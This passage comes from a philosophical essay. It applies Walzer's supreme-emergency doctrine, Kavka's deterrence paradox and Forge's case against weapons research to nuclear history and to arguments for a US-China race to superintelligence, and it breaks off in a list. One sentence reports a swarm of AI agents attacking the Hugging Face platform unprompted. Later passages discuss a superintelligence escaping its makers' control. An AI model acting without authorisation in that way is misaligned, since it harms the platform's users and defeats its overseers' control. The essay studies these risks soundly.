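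Forming the intention to retaliate might be right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that without the intention there is a one-in-ten chance that the enemy will destroy a city of a million people, so the expected loss is 100,000 lives. With it, the chance falls to one in a hundred, but if the attack comes, the defender will destroy an enemy city of the same size. Two million people would then die, so the expected loss is 20,000 lives. The intention saves 80,000 lives on average, although carrying it out would kill a million people and save nobody.

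Kavka assumes that a person should do whatever has the best expected results when three conditions hold: an enormous harm is at stake, people will probably suffer serious injustice if she does anything else, and the best act carries at most a small risk that she will do something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He adds the last condition to accommodate absolutists. Since successful deterrence prevents the occasion for killing, he thinks even an absolutist about killing could accept it. He concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

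On his account, the Wrongful Intentions Principle works well in ordinary life because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and when it succeeds, the intended act never happens. The person who forms it need not want to kill anyone.

There are two obvious ways to avoid Kavka's paradox. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny, like Ramsey, said that forming the intention was wrong. David Gauthier said that if it was right to form the intention, it was also right to carry it out. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, sided with Kavka, though he admired Gauthier for distinguishing the few paradoxical cases of deterrence from all the others. Opponents of nuclear weapons don't need to win this dispute. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, thinks there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence, but that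 the argument from conditional intention isn't one of them.

An absolutist can refuse Kavka's offer, as he recognises, by extending the prohibition from killing to intending to kill. Anscombe would have good reason to do so. On her view, the bomber who aims at civilians is a murderer because of what he intends, while a pilot who kills the same number by accident may not be. If intention matters so much there, it would be strange if it didn't matter when a government gives its missile crews their orders. But an absolutist who extends the prohibition must accept ten times the risk that the million people in the example die, so that nobody forms a bad intention that will probably never be acted on. That is much harder to accept than the prohibition in the case of Hamburg, because this time the prohibited act may have no victims.

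Kavka's argument also bears on the people who build the weapon. He argues that rational and good people can't form the deterrent intention, even if they ought to, because they can see that they would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. He calls such a person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue." To form the intention, they would have to become worse, for instance through re-education that made them care more about revenge than about innocent lives. If the stakes are high enough, Kavka thinks, they should try. He also thinks that someone already corrupt enough to have the intention may do wrong by reforming, and he suggests that the nuclear powers may be examples.

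An easier way, which Kavka takes from the literature on threats, is for her to pass control of the retaliation to someone vengeful or to a machine that fires automatically. This is close to what a scientist does when he builds a bomb for his government's deterrent. Rotblat could truthfully say that he never imagined dropping the bomb, because other people would be in charge of it. In a footnote, Walzer denies that the automatic machine removes the guilt. The people who designed the program and the leaders who ordered it have planned the second attack and intend it to happen if the first one does. A physicist who knows that the threat depends on officers ready to fire can't disown their readiness, because he is supplying the weapon they would fire.

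Ramsey tried to design a deterrent that needed no immoral intention. A government could aim only at military targets and rely on the enemy's fear of how many civilians would die nearby. If that wasn't frightening enough, merely possessing nuclear weapons would be an implicit threat, because no enemy could be certain that his cities would be safe in the confusion of a war. As a last resort, the government could make itself look ready to destroy cities without being ready to do so.

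Walzer doubts these differences matter, since each policy still works by making people fear a massacre. He is too dismissive about bluffing, because a president who has secretly resolved never to fire at a city has not committed himself to murder. But his bluff depends on submarine crews and missile officers who believe the order may come and have trained to obey it. They are not bluffing, and neither are the engineers who make sure the weapon will work.

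A builder's guilt depends largely on whether the threat is justified. If Kavka is right and the situation meets his four conditions, the people who make the weapon are helping with something permissible. If Ramsey is right, they are helping with something murderous, even though they have killed nobody.

### An emergency that never ends

Walzer calls the nuclear threat immoral but allows governments to go on making it. He argues that a country can't defend itself in any ordinary way against an enemy willing to use the bomb, and can compensate only by making the immoral threat to reply in kind. He writes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". He considers deterrence a bad way of coping with that condition, but thinks there may be no other practical one in a world of sovereign states that distrust each other.

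Walzer's argument for nuclear deterrence is far from the doctrine he applied to Churchill. That doctrine required a close danger and a monstrous enemy, with Nazism as the standard. Walzer says the argument for deterrence doesn't depend on thinking Stalinism a great evil, though that view is plausible. It is enough that a nation would lose its independence by surrendering to nuclear blackmail, and the kind of enemy makes little difference. The nuclear danger has also lasted since 1945. It may be close on some days, as it was during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, but hardly on every day.

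He could reply that governments need less of an excuse for a lesser wrong. Britain was killing people in 1940, whereas a state that deters successfully kills nobody, and Walzer stresses how bloodless the policy has been. That seems right, but it means that the permanent emergency can't permit using the weapons, though it may permit building them, possessing them and threatening to use them. Walzer doesn't claim that it permits use. He calls retaliation "an act of pure destructiveness", because by then there would be nothing left to defend.

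Many governments can also use this excuse. Walzer says that any state that faces a nuclear-armed enemy and can build its own bomb will probably do so, and that each new balance of terror is justified, or not, in the same way as the first. If every state with a nuclear-armed rival always has this permission, then the exception has become the rule for those states. Their emergencies also reinforce one another. Pakistan keeps its nuclear weapons because of India's, which India keeps partly because of Pakistan's. Neither government can end the danger alone, so neither quite fails the test about self-made emergencies, but together they are creating the danger that each cites to justify its weapons.

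The duty Walzer attaches to this could keep it an exception. He says that supreme emergency is "never a stable position", and that governments must seize opportunities to escape it, even at some risk to themselves. Their record is mixed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and now has a little over 12,000. But allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) carries a warning from the president of the UN General Assembly that the total will probably grow. The president noted that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February without a successor, leaving those weapons without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

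The concession Kavka made to absolutists also weakens over time. He allowed the deterrent intention only where it brought a small risk of deliberately killing the innocent. A risk of one in a hundred may count as small for a single year, but if it stays the same every year for fifty years, the chance that deterrence fails at least once is about 40 per cent. A consequentialist might still favour the deterrent, because the danger of having none also accumulates. But an absolutist who accepted it as a short-term measure would have no reason to accept it as a permanent one. Xolisa Mabhongo, a South African ambassador, made the same point without numbers in November 2026, saying that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons for ever and never using them "defies credibility".

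The physicists of 1940 had an excuse for working on the bomb, but it lasted only until they learned that the German programme was not a threat. If the emergency were permanent, it would excuse every weapons designer since. It would also have given Rotblat no reason to leave Los Alamos, because there would always have been another enemy. He says he heard Groves name the next one, the Soviet Union, over dinner.

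### Designs last longer than wars

The philosopher John Forge thinks the wrong begins with the research, before the threat. Forge (2012), in *Designed to Kill*, argues that it is wrong to take part in weapons research because its primary purpose is to produce the means to harm people, and that every attempt to justify taking part fails. Forge (2019), in *The Morality of Weapons Research*, gives the argument in three steps: research is the first stage in producing weapons, weapons are means to harm, and harming without justification is always wrong.

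Forge is not relying on pacifism, so he has to allow that some harm in war may be justified. If a weapon will be used only to repel murderous invaders, its designer seems to have helped with justified harm. In an earlier article, also called *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge said that the engineer's duty not to provide the means to harm is not absolute. He therefore needs a further argument for why a good cause isn't enough to justify building the weapon.

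This is because a weapons researcher produces a design, from which people can make any number of weapons, and the design is still there after the war that prompted it has ended. The researcher can't choose who will have it by then. Forge also holds that no weapon is inherently defensive, so the researcher can't make one suitable only for good causes. A shield protects an aggressor as well as his victim. The justice of the present war applies only to the design's first few years of use. If an engineer is responsible for the uses to which people can put his designs, as Forge believes, he must also answer for all the later uses, and he can't know what they will be.

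The assault rifle illustrates Forge's point. Mikhail Kalashnikov, a Soviet tank sergeant, began designing guns after German troops wounded him in 1941. It would be hard to find a better cause than resisting the German invasion, but decades later child soldiers in Africa were carrying rifles of his design.

*Designed to Kill* has a chapter on supreme emergency and research in the Second World War. Forge concludes that no justification for weapons research succeeds, so he can't exempt the Manhattan Project. The history of the bomb supports his point about persistence. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists got the design partly from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee whom Peierls had recruited to work with him in Birmingham. Within about four years of the first Los Alamos test, the Soviet government had the design,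 though Fuchs was the only one of the Birmingham physicists who had meant to arm it.

Frisch and Peierls understood that even a few pages of research calculations could help the enemy they feared. They asked the British government to keep their memorandum secret because any rumour of it might set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines".

An obvious reply to Forge is that the natural facts that make a bomb possible persist too. Physicists in several countries had published work on fission by 1939, so someone would have built a bomb eventually, and the Manhattan Project only brought it forward, perhaps by five or ten years. This is a good reason not to hold the project's scientists responsible for the whole nuclear age. But they are still responsible for bringing the bomb forward, which led to the destruction of two cities.

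A better reply is that if Germany had been building a bomb, refusing to build one would not have kept the design out of the world, because it would have persisted in Nazi hands. A British physicist who believed in 1940 that Germany was building one was choosing who would have the bomb first, and the design's persistence gave him a reason to build as well as a reason to refrain. This reply holds only as long as the rival really is building. If the rival isn't, someone who builds out of fear creates the lasting danger she meant to prevent.

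Another objection is that Forge's argument would also rule out designing weapons that a country needs to defend itself. Britain survived the summer of 1940 largely because of fighter aircraft that its engineers had designed in the 1930s. If they had all taken his advice, the country would have faced the Luftwaffe in biplanes or with no fighters at all. Forge says he isn't a pacifist, but a country that may fight but not design weapons is not much better off than one that may not fight. Alex Leveringhaus, in praise that the publisher quotes, says that Forge has presented "a formidable challenge for practical ethics" and that how to deal with it remains to be seen.

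Persistence matters more for some weapons than for others. A fighter aircraft is obsolete in ten or twenty years, and a Spitfire can't easily destroy a city. A bomb design that could destroy a city in 1945 can still do so now. Forge's argument therefore seems to go too far as a case against all weapons research, but it gives a serious reason to treat weapons of mass killing differently. A government that bombs cities because it wrongly believes it is in a supreme emergency can stop when it discovers its mistake. If it builds a new weapon of mass killing because of the same mistake, it can later dismantle the bombs, as South Africa did, but it can't be sure of eliminating the knowledge of how to build them.

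This makes building worse than using in one respect, although building kills nobody directly. Leaders starting such a project need better evidence of the danger than they would for a step they could reverse, and in 1940 that evidence was thin.

### What the law forbids

International law prohibits even developing two kinds of weapon. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses almost the same words, "never under any circumstances", and also prohibits use and military preparations for use. Neither treaty makes an exception for a people facing extermination.

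The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, follows this pattern and goes further. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty's members may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or help another state to do so. They have therefore accepted a rule very close to Ramsey's and a ban on the kind of work that Frisch and Peierls recommended.

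The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the court gave its advisory opinion on 8 July 1996. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no "comprehensive and universal prohibition" of the threat or use of nuclear weapons as such. They all agreed that any use would have to comply with the law of armed conflict. They split seven to seven on the main question, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to decide it. The court held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the rules of armed conflict, but it could not "conclude definitively" whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when "the very survival of a State would be at stake".

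The tied vote makes the judges look more permissive than they were. Three of the seven who voted against, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma, did so because they thought nuclear weapons unlawful in every case. So ten of the fourteen judges thought using them would be unlawful at least in general.

The circumstance that the court left open resembles Walzer's supreme emergency but differs in two ways. The judges referred to the survival of a state, which is a lower bar than the survival of a people. A state can cease to exist without a massacre, as Czechoslovakia did. The judges also declined to decide the question, so a government that cites the opinion as a licence is relying on permission that the court did not give.

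The court agreed with Ramsey about threats, saying that if a particular use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. But it declined to rule on the policy of deterrence, and nobody had asked it about building or possessing nuclear weapons. It found unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations to a conclusion. This is much like Walzer's view that states in a permanent emergency have a duty to look for a way out of it.

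| | Research | Building | Possession | Threat | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No general ban | Ban | Ban | No express ban | Separate ban in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No general ban | Ban | Ban | Ban on military preparations for use | Ban |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | No general ban | Ban, including testing | Ban | Ban | Ban |
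| International Court of Justice, 1996 | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling | Unlawful where use would be | Generally unlawful; extreme self-defence left open |

None of the three treaties bans research in general. Their prohibitions start with development, and the line between research and development is often hard to find, because a laboratory working on a vaccine may need the same germ as one working on a weapon. The law doesn't go as far as Forge, but it does reject the view that only using a weapon is wrong.

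The moral weight of these texts is open to question. The nuclear ban came into force in January 2021, and allAfrica reported that it had 75 member states and a further 26 signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined, and a treaty binds only its members. Most of those members are giving up a weapon they had no means or wish to build.

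At their meeting in March 2025, members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) declared that deterrence depends on a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025). A state that keeps the bomb to save itself also endangers countries that have no part in its quarrel, so any defense of the bomb based on survival must consider their survival too.

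Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, including every nuclear-armed state except Israel, but this is weaker evidence against supreme emergency than it seems. A state can more easily renounce one weapon of mass killing absolutely if it keeps another, and when Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, he still had thousands of nuclear weapons for an emergency. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

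All three treaties also let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The prohibitions have no exception for emergencies, but a government that judges for itself that it is in one, as Walzer's leader does, can give notice and leave. North Korea used a similar clause in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had barred it from acquiring nuclear weapons, and tested a bomb three years later.

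A state must give about three months' notice to leave the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, and a year's notice to leave the one banning nuclear weapons. If it is at war when that year ends, it remains bound until it is no longer a party to the conflict. If Britain had belonged to a nuclear treaty with these terms and given notice after the fall of France in June 1940, it could not lawfully have started building a bomb until the war was over.

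## What emergency do AI race arguments claim, and does it pass the tests?

Frisch and Peierls wanted Britain to start work on the bomb because Germany might get it first. Some people in the United States now reason the same way about superintelligence, an AI system that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their race argument is that the United States must build it because China may otherwise build it first.

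Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the American AI company OpenAI, gave the starkest version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as the most capable people. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, another American AI company, wrote that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The next month the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) quotes both as examples of a view that was gaining influence in American politics.

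Survival and superiority are different aims, and only a claim about survival resembles supreme emergency. Britain lost its military superiority in the twentieth century but kept its people, laws and language.

The claimed emergency also has to excuse an act that would otherwise be wrong. A country doesn't need an emergency to justify building useful software, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be able to destroy another country's nuclear forces, and a race to build it would expose people everywhere to the danger of a war or of a system that nobody controls. Governments ordinarily have no right to impose that danger on people who haven't attacked them.

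### Where the racers stand now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says he now wants AI development to go more slowly, for two reasons. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help to build their successors. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

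Amodei has not given up the race. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for laws including limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still thought stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

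President Donald Trump rejected even a slowdown. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he believes the United States must not lose its lead, and he said that "whoever wins AI wins".

Later that September, after a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which included a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had established the dialogue and expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China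 plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might agree on how to report accidents, but didn't expect them to discuss comprehensive rules for AI.

### Conquest or second place?

Aschenbrenner bases his case on the military value of a technological lead. In 1991 an American-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

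But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, while the United States has thousands. Aschenbrenner therefore has to claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. He suggests sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that make thousands of interceptors for each missile. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this claim, though nobody can test either view yet. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them.

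Whether Chinese military dominance would be monstrous depends on what China's rulers did with it. Aschenbrenner cites the tens of millions of deaths under Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs, and the threats to conquer and "reeducate" Taiwan. The record is serious, but most of it concerns people the Communist Party already ruled, and he admits he doesn't know the party's intentions. The people of Taiwan have a stronger claim to be in danger than Americans do.

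His best argument is that a dictator with superintelligence could use robot police, mass surveillance and nearly perfect lie detectors to stay in power forever. Primoratz left enslavement off his list of moral disasters partly because enslaved people can hope for freedom. A dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would remove that hope. If China were about to impose one on other countries, the danger would pass the test of kind, even without a massacre.

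Much of what people mean by losing the race is far milder, such as a Chinese company selling better models or China's economy growing faster. The education writer Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also count. The worst outcome Aschenbrenner describes is monstrous enough, but he hasn't shown that coming second would lead to it.

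### How close is it?

Estimates of when the technology will arrive differ by decades. Aschenbrenner expected AGI in about 2027. According to Semafor, Amodei thought in January 2026 that powerful, world-transforming AI could be two years away. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimates have since fallen quickly, that many people now expect AGI within ten years, and that a few think it has already arrived. Given the acceleration Amodei describes, the older survey offers little reassurance.

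But the racers fear that China will conquer the United States with superintelligence, not just that the technology will arrive. For that to happen, somebody has to be able to build it, China has to get it first, its lead has to be decisive, and its leaders have to use it for conquest. Suppose the chance that anyone can build it within five years is 50 per cent, and that the later steps have chances of 20, 50 and 20 per cent, each given the earlier ones. With these invented figures, the chance of the catastrophe in that period is 1 per cent. That would justify a great deal of expense and diplomacy, but it would not meet Walzer's requirement that the disaster be close.

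The physicists of 1940 could partly answer this by arguing that their last chance to start was close. The United States can't make that argument, because its companies started long ago and are ahead, and its government is deciding whether to slow down.

How much the United States can slow down without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead, and observers disagree about how large that is. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten them.

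Neither estimate does much to support the argument for racing, because the case for an emergency is strongest when building first is most likely to end badly. If the lead is long, there is time to be careful. Aschenbrenner himself wants to "cash in" part of the lead for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical moment. If the lead is only two months, he says, there will be no margin for safety, and the country will have to rush through the most dangerous stage.

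### What else could governments do?

The most ambitious alternative is an agreement not to build superintelligence. Governments would have to be able to check that others were keeping to it. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because building superintelligence would require enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could add evidence.

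Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, since they think a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. That is harder to believe now than in 2024 because, on Amodei's account, companies that sell AI to the public are using it to build its successors. Inspectors may therefore be unable to tell a dangerous project from normal business by looking at the buildings, and would need people inside, such as the evaluators Amodei proposes. Rendall and colleagues also warn that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement might therefore delay superintelligence for years but not permanently.

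Aschenbrenner thinks any such treaty would collapse even sooner. When the superpowers reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country that cheats for that long may win. This is a good objection to a treaty that nobody can monitor closely, but it is weaker if monitoring would expose a new data centre long before it was ready to use.

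Governments can also slow a rival without an agreement. Both Amodei and Aschenbrenner support American limits on selling advanced chips to China. But the US government has repeatedly loosened those limits and has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing. The loosened limits are also strong evidence that the US hasn't exhausted other means, just as licensing the sale of aircraft engines to Germany would have undermined a British claim of supreme emergency in 1940.

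Better security is another neglected measure. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American AI companies and steal their methods, or even a finished system. If that is still true, American advances also help China, and a country worried about China should secure its laboratories before it speeds up its research.

Nuclear deterrence still works as well as it did before anyone talked about superintelligence, and it will keep working unless Aschenbrenner is right about submarines and drones. Governments could also favour AI that helps defenders more than attackers, though nobody yet knows how far that is possible. And they could share safety methods, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a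 Soviet accident would have been a disaster for the United States too.

Some of these measures may fail, but governments have barely tried most of them, so it is premature to claim that only building first can work.

### Would winning remove the danger?

Frisch and Peierls hoped that a British bomb would deter a German one. Aschenbrenner has a similar plan. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and proliferation. Under this plan, China would accept because it would know it had lost.

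Katzke and Futerman argue that this plan fails on its own assumptions. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers that a country would have to survive to win.

The first is war. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, China's leaders would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres and chip factories before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the conflict limited. America could escape this danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win. But if China didn't understand the stakes, America would have no reason to race. A project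 of this size is unlikely to stay secret. And if China expected to win, it would be so close behind that neither side could spare time for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the work, America has no lead, but keeping them out gives China more reason to attack.

Another danger is that the country loses control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they point out that a system able to overpower the world's armies could also overpower its makers' army. An advance sudden enough to be decisive would leave very little time to develop ways to control the system, and a race would draw people away from that work.

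The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that the winners of the race destroy the democracy they were defending. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project director or a few security officials, would have as decisive an advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese. They think this would make a coup much easier. Even without a coup, a small group would have built the most powerful technology in history in secret and without asking the public.

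Rendall and colleagues also describe three risks, but a different set: war, loss of control, and the possibility that the United States races and loses. They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack first, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centres over apparently harmless research. Rendall and colleagues worry more about crises. A race could push governments to hand nuclear decisions to machines, and it would make each side less sure how strong the other was. It would also make disputes over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, even more dangerous.

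Supporters of a race can escape the trap by denying that superintelligence would be decisive. The first country to build it would then be richer and better armed, but other nuclear powers could still deter it. China would have little reason to start a war to stop an American project, but America would have just as little reason to fear a Chinese project, so there would be no emergency to justify the race. This is the strongest point in *The Manhattan Trap*, and Aschenbrenner partly concedes it when he warns that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". His answer is for America to build a lead so large that China gives up, but he doesn't explain why China's leaders would wait while America built that lead.

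### Who started it?

A government can't plead an emergency that it is creating and could still end. This rule is especially hard for the race argument to meet, because Aschenbrenner says that China will "wake up" when it sees American companies make dramatic progress, and doesn't say that it was already racing when he wrote. On his account, the American effort would set off the Chinese effort that is supposed to justify it.

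Rendall and colleagues think this could still happen. They see little sign that China is sprinting towards superintelligence, and they see less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public does and may gain from the policies they recommend. The Indian Express noted that Amodei's company was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published his September essay. None of this proves that the companies are wrong or insincere. Compton's warning about Germany also suited him, and he had real grounds for fear. But Walzer requires leaders to check that their fear isn't self-serving, and they should be slow to accept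 the word of people who profit from that fear.

The evidence about China is also mixed. McGuire thinks its leaders want to catch up, but they may want to catch up in AI generally without aiming at superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman stress that a country can try to keep a general lead in technology without joining the race to superintelligence, and this applies to China as much as to America.

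The companies are in a similar position to the governments. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* in December 2026 that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and inducing others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks the lead also lets his company draw its competitors towards safer habits. He can fairly say that Anthropic alone couldn't stop the race. OpenAI could say the same, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees that the industry should pace itself. If the leading companies could slow down together and don't, none of them can treat the others' speed as outside its control. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help, which partly excuses the companies but not the government.

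The rule stops applying once nobody can call off the danger. If China's leaders would keep racing whatever the United States did, America would face a danger made by someone else, even if America had helped to start it. The obvious way to find out whether they would is to offer to stop together and see what they do, since speculating about their intentions can't settle it. Walzer thought the United States owed Japan an attempt at negotiation before it used the atomic bomb, and by the same reasoning the racers owe China one before they plead necessity.

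### If only one side stops

The main reply from those who favour racing is that a country that stops alone doesn't stop its rival. Katzke and Futerman accept this and give an example. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of its superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that cares only about national survival, and counts a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, will build. The example leaves out the risk of war. If building also added ten percentage points of risk from war, the two options would be equal. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 per cent to 5 would make not building the safer choice.

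Katzke and Futerman aren't asking for a halt by one side. They argue that governments are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be left behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with these scores:

| | Score for a country that holds back | Score for a country that races |
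|---|---|---|
| Its rival holds back | 10 | 2 |
| Its rival races | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. A country that holds back can expect a score of 10*p*, and one that races can expect 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. With these scores, holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Even rather poor inspections could give a government that much confidence that its rival will keep an agreement.

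The result depends heavily on the scores. Someone who favours racing may answer that life under a Chinese superintelligence would be far worse than a zero. If being left behind scores −20 instead, a country should hold back only when it is more than about 72 per cent sure that its rival will too. If winning alone is worth more than 10, there is no trust dilemma, and each side will race even if it is certain that the other won't. Someone who hopes for permanent American superiority may value winning alone that highly, but they would then be pursuing an ambition rather than survival, which supreme emergency does not permit.

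The reply about unilateral halts is therefore correct but limited. It gives the United States a reason to keep some capacity to build while it looks for an agreement, and to insist on good inspections, but not to refuse an agreement or to go as fast as possible while nobody has proposed one.

### Peace, and dangers without an enemy

Walzer wrote for countries at war. The United States and China are at peace, and neither is the victim of the other's aggression, so the race argument fails the first test as it stands. But a superintelligence might win a war before anyone noticed that it had begun, so requiring a war already under way may be too strict. Elsewhere in *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer allows a state to use force before an enemy attacks, but only if the enemy has shown that it means to do harm, is actively preparing to do it, and will become much more dangerous if the state waits.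 That standard is sensible for peacetime emergencies too. China's purchases of computer chips don't meet it, though its preparations against Taiwan might.

The philosopher Per Sandin asked in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (2009) whether the doctrine could cover threats that nobody intends, such as natural disasters. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would be such a threat, at least in the sense that no state would have intended the harm. If the exception is valuable because it can save a people from destruction, it is hard to see why the danger must come from an enemy, since victims lose as much in a flood as in a massacre.

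Extending the doctrine in this way doesn't help the racers. If runaway AI is the emergency, it threatens Americans and Chinese alike, and the obvious response is for both to stop making it. The one remaining argument for building is Amodei's view that well-made AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. That could justify building defensive systems at a careful pace, which is much less than the racers want.

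### What China could claim

Chinese officials could repeat the race argument almost word for word. Aschenbrenner has written that superintelligence will give whoever has it complete dominance over everyone else, and could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. The head of a leading American company has called for robust military superiority. The American president says that whoever wins AI wins. Katzke and Futerman observe that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

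Chinese commentators have made a milder complaint, about China's standing. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's development and keep America's monopoly. China's claim of emergency fails for the same reasons as the American one. American dominance might end the Communist Party's rule or its hopes of taking Taiwan, but neither outcome would be the destruction of the Chinese people, and China has other ways to protect itself.

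If the mere possibility of a monstrous Chinese victory lets the United States claim the supreme emergency exception, then the possibility of a monstrous American victory lets China claim it too. China would then have an excuse to race, and perhaps to attack American data centres. The United States is a democracy and China isn't, which is a good reason to prefer an American lead, and Rawls would allow only a democracy to claim the exception. But Chinese children have done no more than American children to lose their protection from being killed, and a small group that controlled a superintelligence might not answer to American voters for long.

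### What would make the claim true

The race argument doesn't describe a supreme emergency on the evidence available at the end of 2026. It could come to describe one, and people who believe that it will should be able to say in advance what they expect to see. The following observations would together be enough:

1. A rival government has ordered and paid for a programme to reach superintelligence first. Signs would include sudden secrecy among its researchers, state control of its leading companies, and data centres too large for its civilian needs.
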